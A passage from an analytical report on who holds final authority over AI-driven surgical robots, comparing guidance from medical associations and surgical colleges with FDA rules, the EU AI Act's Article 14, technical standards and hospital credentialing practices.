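The argument from unusual cases is stronger, at least for now. Granados and colleagues expect AI that learns from past data to struggle with emergencies, outliers and operations that nobody has done before. The recordings used to train gallbladder robots excluded organs with abnormal anatomy, which supports their view. But this argument gives no reason to prefer the surgeon's judgment in a routine operation with thousands of examples in the training data, and it will weaken as the data improve. Unusual cases are also a problem for the three-step scheme. During a sudden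 haemorrhage, the surgeon has no time to compare confidence intervals, and the estimates are probably at their least reliable. Someone also has to notice that a case is unusual, because software may give a confident estimate for anatomy that was absent from its training data.

Finally, they argue that operating teams organise decisions around surgeons because surgeons generally have the best access to what is happening in an operation and understand it best. This is clearest in open surgery, where often only the surgeon and the assistants can see into the wound. A robot can reduce that access. In its good practice guide *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), the Royal College of Surgeons of England warns that a surgeon at a console may be away from the sterile area, have no sense of touch and be unable to see the patient directly. The bedside assistant may be the first to notice a robotic arm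 pressing on the patient, and the anaesthetist the first to see the blood pressure fall.

Granados and colleagues' own history of surgery also weakens this argument. Until the 1980s, they write, other members of the team couldn't see or do as much as the surgeon. Cameras then put the operation on a screen, and nurses and assistants took on more responsibility. If better access to information justifies authority, the sensor-filled operating rooms they predict would justify moving some of that authority again. The surgeon's one remaining advantage would be having usually discussed with the patient which risks are acceptable.

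The article also cites evidence against the scheme. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, and the results were worst for decision-making tasks, which include choosing from a list of options. People working with AI did do better than people working alone, so the scheme could still improve on current practice. But where the software is better than the surgeon, these results suggest that the surgeon's choices would lose some of its advantage. Granados and colleagues say that surgery needs its own experiments on this.

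### Who sees the software's advice

AI could weaken a surgeon's authority without making any decisions. If a screen shows everyone what the software recommends, a trainee can see immediately when the surgeon does something else. Granados and colleagues worry that the team may then become confused about who is in charge. They also worry that sharing AI's output could disrupt communication at critical moments, when judging the output takes considerable expertise, so they want to limit operational information to the core decision-makers. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, the journal's news release, Dasgupta says that a "clear chain of authority" requires presenting AI's insights differently according to role.

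The article itself gives reasons not to narrow information in this way. It says that a surgeon who acts as the sole decision-maker and doesn't address the team's concerns may cause a catastrophe, and that teams that communicate poorly have more complications and deaths. It supports using AI to give staff other than surgeons evidence that helps them speak up, and says that any mechanism that tells the entire team what is happening, and what may happen next, will add value. Limiting what staff can see conflicts with these aims. If the software calculates a 30% chance that the tube about to be clipped is the main bile duct, a nurse whose screen shows only an instruction to load the clip can't warn the team.

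A hospital could reconcile the two aims by deciding separately who sees information and who gives commands. Everyone would see safety warnings, such as doubt about the anatomy or a predicted fall in blood pressure, but only the surgeon would choose among the options and instruct the robot. Forecasts that take expertise to interpret could appear only on the surgeon's screen. This is compatible with showing people different information according to their role, but Granados and colleagues don't specify what every member of the team must see.

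They also propose that robots accept voice commands only from privileged users, to avoid accidental activation. This restriction is sensible for commands that start a movement. If it also applied to the stop command, nurses would have less power over a moving robot than they have during the time-out before the first incision.

### Final authority over a moving robot

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, makes the broadest claim for human authority. In October 2025, it replaced its 2019 statement on augmented intelligence with the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which requires a licensed physician to "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. In a team with several professions, the physician should make sure the others have a say but keeps ultimate clinical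 responsibility.

A doctor can follow this rule when AI reads a scan or proposes a treatment plan, but it's much harder when AI controls a robot's movements. The network tested on rabbits sent new commands five times a second, so a surgeon could approve the task beforehand and interrupt it, but couldn't review each command. The association does accept in its preamble that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, as long as a human is accountable. The most sensible interpretation is probably that the physician has to approve the task and its limits. But the association doesn't explain how AI can perform a task independently if a doctor must review all its outputs, so a hospital can't be sure whether a robot that sews by itself complies.

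The statement has a similar tension over responsibility. It says that the physician must always have final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but also that developers, hospitals and physicians should share liability in proportion to their roles. These positions are compatible if professional responsibility is separate from legal liability, but in practice an injured patient's lawyer is likely to start with the doctor who had the final say.

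The association is stricter than most about preserving doctors' skills. It says that delegating tasks to AI must not erode the abilities doctors need for safety-critical care or for continuing treatment when the system fails. Hospitals should support simulation training, periodic practice and written procedures for failures, so that clinicians can override the AI and perform essential tasks themselves. Read strictly, this guidance would keep stroke robots out of local hospitals where nobody can remove a clot by hand, which might be wrong for patients who live too far from a specialist centre.

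The American Medical Association adopted a similar position at its 2026 annual meeting, where much of the debate concerned insurers that use AI to refuse payment. According to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates also told the association to campaign for laws that would require autonomous and semi-autonomous AI to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician".

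The delegates named diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions, a list broad enough to include surgery. But a patient in the operating room has at least two treating physicians, the surgeon and the anaesthetist, and the policy doesn't specify which of them directs a robot whose movements affect both their jobs. The delegates also asked the association to study how governments might regulate and license AI that performs clinical functions.

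### Rules for the people at the console

Formal surgical guidance is more specific about how authority is divided among surgeons than between a surgeon and a machine. In its December 2025 guide, RCS England acknowledges that the UK has no robust regulatory framework for dividing responsibility between the surgeon and the technology. The guide's detailed recommendations concern the people who use the robot.

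The clearest example is the proctor, an experienced robotic surgeon who supervises one who is still learning. The College considers it essential that the proctor can take control at any point early in training. With a closed console, which only one surgeon can look into, it recommends a second console so that the proctor can do this. With an open console, the proctor can step in as in ordinary surgery. New consultants should do ten operations under a proctor, and surgeons who have completed a robotic fellowship should do five. The College also says that in the UK the proctor's main duty is to the patient, whereas elsewhere it may be to the surgeon in training.

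The surgeon best able to rescue an operation may still lack the legal authority to do so. A visiting proctor from Europe or the United States can advise a British surgeon but can't legally take over part of the operation if it goes wrong, because the proctor isn't registered to practise in the UK. The College says this puts the patient, the surgeon and the hospital in "great jeopardy", and wants the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, to offer temporary registration.

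The surgeon's authority depends on the hospital's permission. In its press release *New guidance demands robust training and governance as robotic surgery rolls out*, the College says every NHS trust should have a governance group to approve surgeons for independent robotic practice, approve new programmes and procedures, and review results.

The guide also gives an example of how a hospital might check that surgeons keep up their skills:

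- Every two years, the surgeon completes ten core simulator exercises with a score of at least 90%.
- The surgeon's records for the last two years show at least 20 highly complex procedures a year, along with other cases agreed with the proctor.
- A surgeon who fails either requirement does the next two operations under a proctor.
- A surgeon who has been inactive for more than 60 days repeats the simulator exercises or operates under observation.
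- Surgeons who do more than 50 cases a year are exempt.

The College calls its numbers indicative because long-term evidence is sparse, but they are still far more concrete than other documents' general calls to maintain skills. Their main weakness is that they measure only skill with the robot, not skill in the keyhole or open surgery that a conversion requires. The College does want trainees to keep learning the older techniques so that they can perform an operation with any of the tools.

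Two other colleges are less prescriptive. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh (RCSEd) describes its recommendations in *Development of new robotic surgical services* as best practice and leaves responsibility for clinical governance with individual hospital trusts and health boards. The Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland (RCSI) says its role is to help surgeons work autonomously, not to impose restrictive regulation. By autonomy it means surgeons' freedom from outside control, whereas robotics researchers use the word for a machine's ability to act without the surgeon's control.

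China goes beyond guidance and regulates robotic surgery as a restricted medical technology. In March 2022 its National Health Commission published a catalogue of 12 such technologies, which Inner Mongolia's health commission (2022) passed on to local hospitals. One is "AI-assisted treatment", defined as the use of a robotic surgical system to assist an operation. This includes ordinary da Vinci operations, even though the surgeon controls every movement. Hospitals in Inner Mongolia that offer robotic surgery must register it with the authority that licensed them. The catalogue entry contains only the definition and a list of procedure codes, with no rule on whether the surgeon or the machine has final authority.

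China's 2017 standard for AI-assisted treatment, which the commission repealed in 2022, regulated robotic surgery without specifying who should decide. It allowed robotic surgery only in departments with at least ten years of clinical work, 50 beds and 1,000 operations a year. The operating room had to measure at least 50 square metres. Such requirements make it more likely that an experienced team is present when something goes wrong.

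### Oversight that depends on risk

The World Medical Association applies one principle to every kind of medical AI. American surgeons have drafted an alternative that varies the amount of oversight. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues begin by noting that surgical software can lead directly to irreversible acts. A doctor usually has time to check a doubtful diagnosis, but a surgeon who cuts the bile duct on bad advice can't undo it. The paper is a working draft from about September 2025, posted on the website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). It still has a reviewer's comments in the margins and isn't the society's official position.

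The draft sorts technology into three tiers:

- **Low risk:** software for planning or analysis that gives no direct guidance during the procedure.
- **Moderate risk:** real-time guidance and semi-autonomous instruments that need human oversight and leave the surgeon in control. One example is a robot that moves the camera in keyhole surgery.
- **High risk:** systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves, as well as new devices with no clear equivalent on the market.

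This is a better basis for dividing authority than a single rule for all AI, because a mistake by a robot with scissors matters more than one by a planning program. But the high-risk tier groups autonomous machines with new ones. Its examples include Versius and MIRA, two robots that a surgeon steers from a console. Because a new machine that makes no decisions is in the same tier as one that cuts by itself, a hospital can learn little from the tier about how closely the surgeon needs to supervise.

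For high-risk systems, Guzman and colleagues want mandatory training, monthly performance reports and "automatic shutdown triggers". They list the triggers among the measures for monitoring products already in use, so they may mean withdrawing an unsafe product from the market. If they mean stopping a robot during an operation, the machine could overrule the surgeon. A shutdown could protect the patient from a faulty movement, but it could also do harm if the robot was holding a bleeding vessel closed. The draft leaves other details unfinished too, giving both the minimum number of procedures in a clinical trial and the deadline for reporting a critical incident as "X".

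### Opinion from surgeons and journalists

Jacobs, a trauma surgeon, compares autonomous surgery with driverless cars, which have no driver to take responsibility for passengers. Jacobs prefers aviation as a model because it became safe through common standards, training and certification, and calls on the profession to develop similar standards for AI, as the American College of Surgeons and the Joint Commission once did for surgical safety. Jacobs doesn't propose who should be able to overrule whom, and the viewpoint carries a disclaimer that it isn't College policy.

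Jacobs also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4. That is misleading as a description of ordinary practice, since Lee and colleagues counted no robots at that level, though some reviewers put bone-milling machines there. The viewpoint is most useful on consent, where Jacobs argues that patients must understand who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable if it goes wrong. The hospital has to settle who is accountable before a surgeon can explain it to patients.

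*AI in the OR: Ethics and the Evolving Role of Surgeons* (Congdon, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, summarises the consensus more firmly than the evidence allows. Its key points include the claim that surgeons "must remain the final decision-makers". In the main text, Congdon writes only that the surgeon "should likely be" the one to decide, and supports this with a focus group comment from a surgeon that responsibility is ultimately the surgeon's. It is fair for the person who takes the blame to have control, but this doesn't show that patients do better when surgeons make the final decision.

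Congdon also sees a threat to surgeons' authority from hospitals. Managers who want to treat more patients could standardise the use of autonomous systems, leaving surgeons less freedom to operate as they think best. The World Medical Association, anticipating part of this problem, wants hospitals to respect clinical judgment and opposes making the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. But surgeons may have trouble enforcing such principles. Congdon quotes a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* that describes surgeons' involvement in governing these tools as scattered, and that of technology developers and hospital administrators as constant.

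### The documents compared

The table runs roughly from binding rules to opinion.

| Issuer and date | Force | Who decides | Who may overrule | Monitoring and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Health Commission, March 2022 | Binding catalogue | Not stated in the catalogue entry | Not stated in the catalogue entry | Hospitals register their use of surgical robots |
| RCS England, December 2025 | Formal guidance | A surgeon whom the hospital has approved | A proctor, during training | Governance group reviews results; indicative skill checks |
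| World Medical Association, October 2025 | Policy statement | Physician | Physician; patients may dispute AI's advice | Continuous monitoring of AI; regular practice and plans for failures |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | Policy that guides lobbying | Treating physician | Not specified | Auditable data on safety; training in AI tools |
| Guzman and colleagues, about September 2025 | Working draft | Surgeon, with oversight according to risk | Possibly the device, through automatic shutdown | Performance reports; checks on users' competence |
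| Granados and colleagues, May 2026 | Opinion article | Surgeon, from AI's options | Surgeon; other staff may raise concerns | Stronger monitoring after approval; upkeep of manual skills |
| Jacobs, June 2026 | Opinion article | Left open | Left open | Calls for standards; warns against rewarding speed |
| Congdon, July 2026 | News article | Surgeon | Not specified | Reports concern that newer surgeons may lose skills |

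### When a surgeon should defer

The documents that give a doctor the final say don't specify how quickly a supervising surgeon must be able to stop a robot. They also don't make clear whether an anaesthetist or nurse may stop it against the surgeon's wishes. Their largest omission is that they don't explain when overruling the machine would be a mistake.

Suppose that for a certain choice between two options, the software is right 95% of the time and the surgeon 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 such decisions they would disagree about 140 times, and the software would be right in 95 of those cases. A surgeon who always overruled the software would therefore be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements. In a real operation the surgeon may have information the software lacks, such as that blood is collecting outside the camera's view. That would be a good reason to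 overrule the software, and a much stronger one than a general feeling of confidence.

Granados and colleagues come closest to a rule. They want surgeons to rely on a system in proportion to how reliable it has proved in each context. But they don't suggest how reliable a system should be before a surgeon follows it against their own judgment, or who should assess this.

Hospitals could collect the evidence for such a rule. The World Medical Association recommends tracking AI's recommendations and how they relate to the final clinical decisions. By combining these records with patients' results, a hospital could learn in which situations its surgeons were right to overrule the software. However, the association also wants hospitals to use data that identify a clinician only for purposes the clinician has agreed to, and never to penalise the clinician. Those conditions may make surgeons more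 willing to take part, but they would also allow those who overrule the software most often to decline.

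## What device regulators require of human control

Device regulators oversee the companies that make surgical robots, rather than the surgeons whom professional bodies address. They decide whether a company may sell a robot and on what conditions. They seldom state who is in charge in the operating room, but they usually set these conditions on the assumption that a surgeon is. In the United States, the FDA sets them through a robot's intended use and labelling, required tests and other controls, and user training. The European Union has also written human oversight of AI into law.

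### How an authorisation assumes a surgeon

A robot's intended use is the purpose its maker may market it for. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes robotically assisted surgical devices as technology that lets the surgeon "control and move surgical instruments", a description that wouldn't fit a machine that chose where to cut.

The FDA once cleared surgical robots as general-purpose tools. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) reported that by 2021 it was clearing new ones for specific uses. They objected that the agency was regulating robots almost as if they were treatments responsible for patients' long-term results. Medtronic, for example, could at first market its Hugo robot in the United States only for urology. In November 2026, the company announced clearance for upper abdominal operations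 such as gallbladder removal and gastric bypass, and for appendectomy and groin hernia repair (Medtronic, 2026). The clearance lists the operations but leaves the decisions within each one to the surgeon.

A device's intended use restricts the company much more than the surgeon. American doctors may generally use an authorised device for purposes the authorisation doesn't cover, because the FDA regulates products and not the practice of medicine. When the agency became concerned about robotic mastectomy, it reminded doctors and patients that nobody had established the procedure's safety and effectiveness. The FDA can stop a company from advertising a robot for unsupervised cutting, but it doesn't station inspectors in operating rooms to check that surgeons are watching.

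MIRA, a miniature robot for removing part of the bowel, is an example of what the FDA requires of a console robot. No equivalent device was on the market when the FDA authorised MIRA in February 2024, so the agency wrote special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024) reproduces some of them. The company must test the accuracy of the robot's movements, the reliability of its instruments and the performance of its user interface. It must also analyse software hazards, collect data after the robot goes on sale and update the labelling to match the results. MIRA is for prescription use by trained physicians, according to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, and users and hospitals must complete a training programme specific to the device.

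These regulatory controls make the surgeon's control work in practice, since a surgeon can't direct the instruments properly if they drift from the commanded position or the console is easy to misread. None of them gives the surgeon a right to overrule the robot. They also rest on the assumption that a competent operator is the main safeguard, which becomes less true as the robot does more by itself.

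### When the robot acts by itself

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most surgical robots are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a moderate-risk device has no equivalent, the maker can use the De Novo process, as MIRA's maker did. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

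A comparison with existing robots favours human control. Surgeons steer nearly all of those robots, so a new console robot can be compared with many devices, but one that cuts by itself can be compared with few or none. Agler (2026), deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, warned in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval.

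Agler's examples include two cleared products that recognise and track surgical instruments in the camera image. When an instrument leaves the picture, software from Covidien, a Medtronic company, marks on the screen where it went. Moon Surgical's Maestro robot moves the camera itself to keep a chosen instrument centred. The FDA cleared both through 510(k), so it doesn't treat every autonomous movement as high-risk. This route could also allow autonomy to increase gradually. One company could compare a slightly more independent robot with Maestro, and the next could compare its robot with that one, without the FDA ever deciding how much autonomy is acceptable.

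The FDA is aware that supervision can fail. Agler's list of risks includes automation bias, a loss of awareness among users who interact less with the device, and errors that the machine carries out before anyone can interrupt it. The suggested remedies include laboratory, animal and clinical studies, and human factors testing, in which typical users operate the device under realistic conditions. For a clip-placing robot, such a test could include deliberate mistakes to measure how often surgeons stop the clip in time, as well as whether the stop button works.

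American law also considers human review when determining whether some software is a medical device. Software that advises a clinician is exempt from FDA regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and another is that it doesn't process medical images or signals from the patient's body. Software that interprets live video of an operation is therefore still a device even if it only gives advice. Agler also gives time-critical output, which would include advice during a sudden haemorrhage, as a reason for FDA oversight.

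### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit before selling robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The draft applies to software-controlled, teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, and robotic catheters, although the FDA says some of the draft's recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

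The word "supervision" makes the boundary uncertain. A surgeon who watches a robot place clips is supervising it, but the robot is also acting autonomously during that step. A console robot with one automated function could therefore fall on either side of the boundary. The final guidance would be clearer if it graded each function separately.

The FDA's 50-page draft guidance sets criteria for areas including system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Several of these determine how much control a surgeon really has.

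Latency, the delay between a surgeon's movement and the robot's response, can leave the surgeon with the same authority but much less control. Suppose the surgeon moves an instrument at 20 mm/s and stops when the screen shows the tip at the target. With a combined delay of 50 milliseconds in the picture and the command, the tip overshoots by 1 mm. At 200 milliseconds it overshoots by 4 mm, which could be enough to enter a neighbouring blood vessel.

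Accurate motion and position control matter for a similar reason. If the instrument doesn't go where the surgeon directs it, the surgeon has to divert some attention to correcting the machine. Labelling lists the uses, patients and conditions the manufacturer has tested. Training is the only item on the list that deals with the surgeon's ability, and how much it protects against depends on what it covers. A course that teaches only normal operation wouldn't prepare a surgeon to take over from a robot that has failed.

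Comments on the draft have mostly concerned the burden on manufacturers. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and evaluation by simulation. Targeted News Service reports that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group for device makers, asked on 23 November for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance.

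A risk-based approach could spare low-risk functions unnecessary tests. But less prescriptive guidance would also give each company more freedom to decide how to show that a surgeon can stop its robot, which would make the results harder for hospitals to compare. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the robot guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations, which companies may depart from if they can meet the legal requirements another way.

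The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on autonomous and remotely operated robots, the main systems that the draft excludes. According to Medmarc, the agenda covered terminology, key technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to describe their experience. The page also explains that, under an executive order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a change in wording that implies nothing about what a surgical robot can do.

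Remote and autonomous robots both weaken the usual safeguard, a surgeon who can step in when something goes wrong. In remote surgery, the surgeon makes every decision but can't walk over to the patient when the connection fails, so a hospital has to station someone there who can take over. An autonomous robot may make many of the decisions itself, and the surgeon standing next to it may notice a problem too late. A regulator would need separate tests for these two failures, even if it covered both in one policy.

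### Grading AI by independence and consequence

A month before the robot guidance, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Its definition covers devices in which such a model is integral to the output or function. That wouldn't include an ordinary da Vinci, but it might include a robot whose network generates instructions in words or sequences of movement.

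The FDA's discussion paper proposes grading the risk of each function on two axes. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes these as the independence of the device's activity and the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the steps on the first axis, from non-directive information to fully autonomous action. On the second axis, the consequences range from limited to severe.

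Clipping the duct during gallbladder removal can be placed at any step of the first axis, depending on how the machine is designed:

| Independence | What the machine does | What the surgeon does | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Shows how likely a tube is to be the main bile duct | Decides whether and where to clip | Severe |
| Action-directing information | Recommends a position for the clip | Accepts or rejects it, then places the clip | Severe |
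| Supervised action | Places the clip | Watches and can interrupt | Severe |
| Fully autonomous action | Places the clip | Nothing | Severe |

Clipping by a robot like SRT-H while a surgeon watches would be a supervised action whose errors could cause severe harm. An automatic camera is also supervised, but its errors usually do less harm, so its overall risk would be lower. Considering both supervision and harm is an improvement on using a single autonomy level, which can give a camera and a pair of scissors the same grade.

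The first axis, supervision, works less well for fast, irreversible actions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would treat a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. But if a clip closes in half a second and the surgeon needs a second to notice that it is misplaced and press stop, the surgeon can prevent only errors that are visible before the clip starts to close. Supervision should probably reduce a function's grade only if the company has shown that supervisors can intervene in time.

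The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the paper also leaves unclear how the two axes relate to Classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the axes but asks the FDA to refine them. Although the chamber represents device makers and AI developers, it wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules.

#### Assessing a machine like a trainee

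Conventional software takes a limited range of inputs, so a company can test it thoroughly. Nobody can test every input that a generative model might meet. The FDA is therefore considering a competency assessment based on how hospitals train and credential doctors. It would have two stages:

1. **Benchmarking** tests the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to handle unfamiliar cases, without involving patients' care. Systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves would face additional tests of that ability.
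2. **Clinical confirmation** checks that the device works as intended in real or realistic conditions. The options range from re-analysing old patient data to a prospective study. One of them is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

Surgery already uses something similar for people, since a resident passes examinations and then operates under supervision. The comparison is weaker for shadow deployment. Software that reads X-rays can shadow a radiologist and give a complete answer for each image. A surgical robot in shadow mode could record where it would have placed a clip, but if the surgeon did something different, nobody could observe the result of the robot's choice, so the robot would eventually have to operate on tissue.

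A trainee's supervisor can also generalise from a few dozen cases, because people who do well in those cases usually cope with slightly different ones. A trained network may fail in ways that no human trainee would, so showing that it is safe takes more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its robot clips the wrong duct in fewer than 3 of 1,000 operations, a company would need about 1,000 consecutive operations without that error. This helps explain why, as Mintz reports, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would add cases quickly, but it would show how often the robot causes an irreversible injury only after patients had been harmed.

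Monitoring would also have to deal with robots that change. In discussing robots that keep learning after approval, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that regulators authorise a device in the form the company submits. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed* calls for changes to licensing pathways, device classes and monitoring, and for standard measures of how humans and robots work together. An update could make a robot more accurate overall while changing the situations in which it fails. A surgeon who had learned to watch for the old failures would then supervise it less effectively until someone explained the new ones.

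National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper isn't even draft guidance and sets no current expectations for companies. Innolitics adds that the paper doesn't address whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers. The paper has attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre behind it, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

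### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses human control more directly. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Surgical robots generally need such an assessment. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer can build them into the machine or specify them for the hospital to put in place.

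The article lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

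Under the first and third requirements, a robot that places clips might have to show the surgeon which tube it has identified as the duct and how certain it is. The fourth would let the surgeon reject that choice and place the clip by hand, but this option is useful mainly before an irreversible step such as a cut.

To meet the requirement for a safe state, the manufacturer has to work out a safe response for each task. A robot holding a bleeding vessel closed should stop moving without letting go, whereas one that is burning tissue should switch off the current immediately.

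The weakest item is awareness of automation bias. A manufacturer could formally meet it with a warning in the manual and an hour of training, neither of which shows that surgeons will notice the robot's errors. The Act separately requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse assigned to watch the robot but not allowed to stop it wouldn't meet that standard.

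The Act's definition of AI also leaves a gap. It covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The definition would cover a robot that learned from recordings how to place clips, but it might not cover a bone-milling robot that follows a fixed path, even though that robot cuts without a surgeon's hand on the tool. The bone-milling robot would still have to meet the EU's ordinary rules for medical devices.

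Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to surgical robots yet. Under the 2024 text, it would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Technical standards

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that a device complies with the law. IEC 80601-2-77, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means the clinical functions whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk. For a console robot, that could include holding an instrument still when the surgeon stops moving.

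A companion technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1, offers guidance on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy but sets no requirements. The four functions it describes, from generating options to monitoring the result, are still useful to a regulator because a company can state which of them it has left to the surgeon and then test whether surgeons can perform them. Monitoring is the hardest to test, since a surgeon may appear to be doing it well until the robot makes a mistake.

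### Selling a robot without a supervising surgeon

In the United States, a company could in principle apply to sell a robot that operates with no surgeon watching. The robot would probably need premarket approval, because the risk is high and nothing comparable is on the market. Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot even at level 4, and the FDA's draft guidance excludes autonomous systems, so the company and the agency would have to agree on most of the tests themselves.

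The tests would have to cover everything the surgeon now does as a safeguard. The robot would need to recognise unusual anatomy, detect its own errors, stop safely and deal with complications such as bleeding. Existing requirements for the interface and for users' training would protect the patient much less, because nobody would be using the interface during the operation.

The FDA would also have to decide what supervision means. Its regulations define a prescription device as one that is safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. A doctor who orders an operation and then leaves might count as supervising it, much as a doctor supervises a drip that a machine controls overnight. If the FDA accepted this, a robot could reach the market without a change in the definition. If the FDA instead required someone to watch the robot and be able to intervene, the company would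 still have to provide a human supervisor.

Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, a robot that nobody can oversee would be unlawful in the EU unless legislators changed the Act. But the article doesn't require the overseer to be a surgeon or to be able to finish the operation by hand. A trained doctor at a small hospital might meet the requirement by understanding a robot that treats strokes, monitoring it and being able to stop it safely.

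## How hospitals assign command and take over from a failing robot

Once a surgical robot is on the market, each hospital decides who may use it and who is in charge when it fails. Written rules are most detailed for remote surgery and least detailed for robots that carry out steps by themselves.

### Permission to use the robot

Even a licensed surgeon needs a hospital's permission, called a privilege, to use its robot. The hospital grants this after checking the surgeon's training and experience, which is called credentialing. RCS England's guide is unusual in describing how to do this, including governance groups and skill checks every two years. Singh (2026), in *Are Hospitals Ready for AI-Powered Surgical Robots?*, cites a report that found only three independent governance guidelines for robotic programmes worldwide, all from the UK. Singh also writes that manufacturers lead most of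 the training. They know their machines best, but they also profit when more surgeons qualify, so they shouldn't be the only judges of who is ready.

Some of the most specific requirements come from the Japan Surgical Society and cover operations that a local and a remote surgeon share. Its *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) require the remote surgeon to be a certified instructor on the particular robot in use. The local surgeon needs board certification, the manufacturer's course and the society's course in remote surgery. They must also have performed the planned operation before, or have had direct instruction from a certified instructor at least once, a modest requirement for the person who has to finish the operation if the connection fails.

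Someone also has to decide what the hospital will use the robot for. George, in *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* (2026), recommends a standing robotics committee with clinical, technical, financial, legal and executive members. The Henry Ford Health System in Michigan has such a committee, and George reports that it improved the use of the robots and reduced dependence on vendors. These benefits are managerial and don't show that patients were safer. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes a review committee that a hospital in Kuwait set up for its remote surgery project. The committee included the hospital director, telecommunications specialists, and representatives of surgery, anaesthesia, nursing and biomedical engineering. Anaesthetists and nurses are useful members because they would have to carry out the emergency plan.

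### Switching on an autonomous function

George uses an imaginary community hospital to show what can go wrong. The hospital buys a robot that can stitch and identify tissue under supervision. The surgical team is well trained and gets good results, but the hospital has no robotics committee, no policy on which autonomous functions staff may activate, and no procedure for reporting software faults. When the software misidentifies tissue during an operation, there is no record of who approved its use. Nobody can separate the surgeon's error from the software's, and the company's engineers don't hear about the problem.

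George's paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it can't show how many hospitals resemble this one. The gap is plausible, though, because most robots on the market leave every movement to the surgeon, so hospitals have had little reason to write such a policy.

A policy would have to settle which autonomous functions are acceptable for which operations, and who approves software updates that change the robot's behaviour. Updates are easy to overlook, and a committee might approve automatic stitching after watching one version, only for surgeons to be using another six months later.

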